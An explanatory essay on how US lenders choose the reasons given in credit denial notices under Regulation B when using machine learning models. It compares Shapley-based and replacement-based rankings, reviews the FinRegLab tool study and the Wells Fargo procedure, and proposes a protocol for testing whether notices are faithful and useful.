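A US lender that denies credit must send the applicant a notice, usually called an adverse action notice, that gives the principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Lenders must also send one when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lenders were already using machine learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week.

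Credit denial notices are a good test case because the law sets a standard of accuracy for them and applicants may act on them.

### What the law requires

Congress created the duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B puts it into effect. Under the regulation's official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason for the denial. These requirements are more explicit about accuracy than most of the EU rules.

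However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could list "length of credit history" and "credit utilisation" without mentioning that, in the loan model, each matters only when combined with the other.

The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either people at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants, then name the factors where she falls furthest short. This works well for a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. The loan model assigns 4 points jointly to short history and high utilisation, so the lender must first decide how to divide them.

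Congress had two purposes in requiring these notices. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain themselves. The notice should also show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their position or correct a mistake. An inaccurate notice defeats both purposes, because it lets a lender hide a discriminatory reason behind a harmless one and leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

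The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons for denying credit even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew both in 2025, along with much other guidance. In April 2026 it published a rule that removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The rule left in place the ban on intentional discrimination and the duty to give accurate reasons.

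### Seven companies' tools on the same models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford on the most thorough public test of the software behind such notices. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated tools from Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They also ran open-source tools themselves. A workshop paper with the same title (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) lists these as SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

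Every company received the same four models, trained on real credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The two simple models were a logistic regression with more than forty features and a small neural network. The two complex models, a larger neural network and a collection of decision trees built with XGBoost software, used all 652 features. Four companies also contributed their own models.

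The researchers defined fidelity as reliably identifying the features that matter to a prediction, and tested it for denials in two ways. First, they looked for applicants similar to the person denied and checked whether the model tended to reject them too. Second, they changed the named features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the named ones.

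Some tools passed both tests, even on complex models. Others did no better than the correlated features or even the random ones. Tools with poor fidelity also performed poorly on simple models, but the gap between the best and worst was wider on complex models.

The random comparison is easy to copy on the loan model. Suppose all sixteen combinations of factors are equally common, and each explanation names two factors:

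| Factors named | Share denied among applicants with both | Fall in score when both improve |
|---|---|---|
| H, U (history and utilisation) | 75% | 4 |
| D, Q (delinquency and inquiries) | 25% | 5.5 |
| Average of all six possible pairs | 50% | 6.1 |

The top two Shapley factors, D and Q, do worse than a random pair on both tests. H and U pass the first test but fail the second, because improving either one alone removes their whole joint penalty. A random choice is hard to beat here only because all four factors matter. With 652 features, most of which do little for any one applicant, a tool that can't beat a random choice has a serious problem, and even one that can may still put the wrong reason first.

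Consistency meant whether different tools named the same features for the same model. Blattner and colleagues didn't treat it as a virtue in itself, because a good tool shouldn't agree with one that picks features at random. The tools with high fidelity largely agreed with one another, especially once the researchers allowed for correlated features. Much of the remaining disagreement came from fine distinctions. A traditional model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two good tools can choose different features from that set, but a notice that cites late mortgage payments would read the same either way. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped such features into families.

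The study defined usability as whether the information helps someone do what the law intends, which for a denied applicant means improving her chances next time. The study could test this only partly, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide many feature names, and the companies couldn't turn the features they found into the reasons that a notice would state. It therefore couldn't test whether applicants would understand a finished notice.

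The usability results on discrimination show that an explanation can be correct without being useful. Companies recommended dropping the features they had identified as driving racial disparities, but doing so made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for alternative models did much better.

The study is also dated. The researchers last updated it in July 2023, and its credit records end in 2017. Their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders' models get. They also didn't know the true reasons for any decision, so they could rank the tools and compare them with benchmarks but couldn't confirm that any particular notice was correct.

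### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a complete method for choosing the reasons for a denial. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The lender picks an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the reference. It then uses Baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between the denied applicant's score and the reference applicant's score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default.

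They recommend treating closely related features as one factor. Otherwise the calculation uses combinations of values that no applicant could have, and it can divide a score difference oddly among related features. In their simulated example, the calculation attributed 31% of one applicant's score difference to credit inquiries over the past 12 months and 6% to card inquiries over 24 months, although the second count was higher. When inquiries were treated as one factor, it attributed 36% to them.

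On the loan model, with a reference applicant who has none of the four factors, the procedure produces the Shapley list, so a notice with two reasons lists D and Q. Correcting either one alone would leave the applicant's score at 6.5 or 7, above the cut-off of 6. Lower utilisation alone would bring it to 5.5 and get her the loan. The notice doesn't mention utilisation, so if that entry is a reporting error, she has no reason to look for it.

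### The case for each ranking

The best argument for the Shapley ranking is that it divides the joint penalty without counting it twice, so the shares add up to the difference being explained. Shanklin and colleagues show that it also amounts to a faithfulness test. The test involves replacing groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, giving more weight to very small and very large groups, and correlating the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors in each group. The Wells Fargo procedure always selects the notice with the highest correlation. For the loan applicant, the correlation is 0.69 for D and Q and 0.43 for H and U, so the lender could truthfully report that its notice had the highest score in a recognised kind of test.

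The Shapley ranking also handles a penalty that either of two factors can trigger. When both factors are present, replacing one at a time doesn't remove the penalty, so the replacement method gives both a score of zero. If such a penalty were the only ground for a denial, a lender using replacement would have no reason to list in the notice.

The argument for one-at-a-time replacement is that the notice should help an applicant improve her position or find an error, and for that she needs to know which entries would make the most difference. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the Shapley ranking, but they don't conclude that replacement should take its place, partly because of either-or penalties like the one above.

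The goal of deterring discrimination seems to support the same conclusion. Suppose the 4-point penalty applied to people with high utilisation in certain ZIP codes, which can stand in for race. Shapley values would assign only half the penalty to the ZIP code, dropping it to joint third place. A two-reason notice would then omit it, even though the applicant would have got the loan at a different address.

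Another objection to naming D and Q is that the law requires the reasons for the *denial*. Those two factors can't cause a denial by themselves, and Shapley values for the decision, unlike those for the score, rank H and U first. A notice that omits both H and U arguably leaves out principal reasons. The lender could reply, with some force, that the official examples compare scores on individual factors, not decisions. But those examples also specify whom to compare the applicant with, and the choice of comparison group matters a great deal.

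### Which approved applicant to compare with

Nair and colleagues describe several possible references. The lender could use very favourable values or a percentile, such as the median, for every feature. It could also use the closest point at which it would have approved the loan, or the closest one the applicant could reach by changing only certain features. They see drawbacks in using the closest point, because the approval boundary is itself an estimate and a different reference for every customer may be hard to explain.

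Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which produces an excellent applicant with a 1.6% chance of default. The lender denies anyone above 25%, including one applicant at 29.4%. Her score differs from the excellent applicant's by 3.24, but she was only 0.22 over the cut-off. About 93% of the difference that the explanation divides up therefore has nothing to do with getting her approved. The explanation mostly accounts for why she isn't an excellent applicant, rather than why she was denied.

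Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the loan rather than approving it. One of the two official examples uses people who only just passed, and an applicant trying to qualify needs to know what separates her from those people.

On the loan model, this choice largely settles the argument about ranking. The highest score that still gets approval is 5.5, and three kinds of applicant have it. Here are the Shapley values for the same denied applicant against each of them:

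| Reference applicant | H | U | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four factors (score 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D and Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| H, D and Q | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| U, D and Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone who barely passed also has a delinquency and many inquiries, so these can't distinguish her from them. The unmodified Wells Fargo procedure now produces short history, high utilisation or both as reasons.

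Results from real models won't always be this clear, because people just above the passing score can differ from an applicant in many ways. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested how much this matters in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Sudjianto also helped develop the Wells Fargo procedure. The two researchers simulated credit records, trained a model that declined the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or because the model's decision trees sorted them similarly to the applicant.

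Switching between these two rules, which is one setting in the explanation software, changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing it with the true risk formula and keeping the same comparison group, changed the leading reason for only 7%. A lender could therefore affect its notices more by changing that setting than by improving its model.

One applicant had a recent serious delinquency, used 53% of her credit limit and had a credit history of more than 24 years. These are the largest contributions to the difference between her score and the references':

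| Factor | Random near-passing applicants | Similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit (balance, limit and utilisation) | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, all factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so revolving credit hardly distinguished her from them. Everyone in the similar group had delinquencies, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. The data are artificial, and Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, but both reference groups follow the advice to stay near the cut-off.

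With the random group, a notice with two reasons would cite her delinquency and the length of her credit history. She would surely take the second to mean that her history was too short. But the simulated model scores a short history as less risky when utilisation is high, so her long history counted against her. The notice would be faithful to the model, and the lender has no duty to explain further, but it would mislead her.

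Comparing her with the similar group gives her a more practical answer. But if a lender always compares people who have delinquencies with other people who have them, delinquency will tend to rank lower on their notices, however heavily the model penalises it. Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice of comparison group to the lender's policy. That is reasonable as long as the lender fixes the policy before seeing the notices and discloses how many of them the other policy would have changed.

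### A protocol for testing notices

A lender could test its notices in five steps, and so could an auditor who can run the model.

1. State the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. For example: "If any one of these factors had matched the level of applicants who just passed, with everything else the same, we would have approved the loan." This is true of H and U and false of D and Q. For some applicants no single correction is enough, and the notice should then claim that a combination would have been. The lender should also fix the reference group, the grouping of features and the number of reasons at this stage.

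2. Choose the faithfulness test that matches the claim. For the claim above, take a large sample of denied files, correct one named factor at a time, and count how often the decision changes. Correct linked entries together, since a new utilisation figure with the old balance and limit describes nobody. Then do the same with factors the notice left out. If one of those reverses the denial and none of the named ones does, the notice has probably missed a principal reason. Random and correlated features, as in the FinRegLab study, show whether the tool is adding anything.

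3. Vary what shouldn't matter. Rerun the software with a new random seed and with a different sample of people from the same reference group, and record how often the stated reasons change. Repeat this with any other reference rule that the lender could reasonably have adopted. If the notices change a third of the time, the lender needs to justify its rule, because averaging the two sets of reasons would only hide the choice. Finally, change something that should matter. When an applicant's utilisation falls to a normal level, the notice should stop citing it.

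4. Test what applicants understand and what they would do next. Randomly give people the current notice, a revised one or a content-free one such as "your application did not meet our criteria". Ask what each reason means and which entry they would check or change first, then make that change in the file and rerun the model. The main result is the share of people whose chosen step leads to approval. To detect a rise from 30% to 45% reliably, the lender needs about 160 people in each group. Some of the files should contain a planted error, to find out whether the notice leads anyone to it. Reasons such as "revolving credit" need particular attention, because they don't tell the applicant whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

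5. Publish the results, including the failures. Outsiders need the exact claim, the reference rule, the date and version of the model, and the results of each test for different kinds of applicant. An average could conceal that the notices work well for people with long credit histories and badly for everyone else. The lender should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or changes the explanation software. If it reports that 8% of its notices named nothing that would have changed the decision, a regulator knows which files to ask for.
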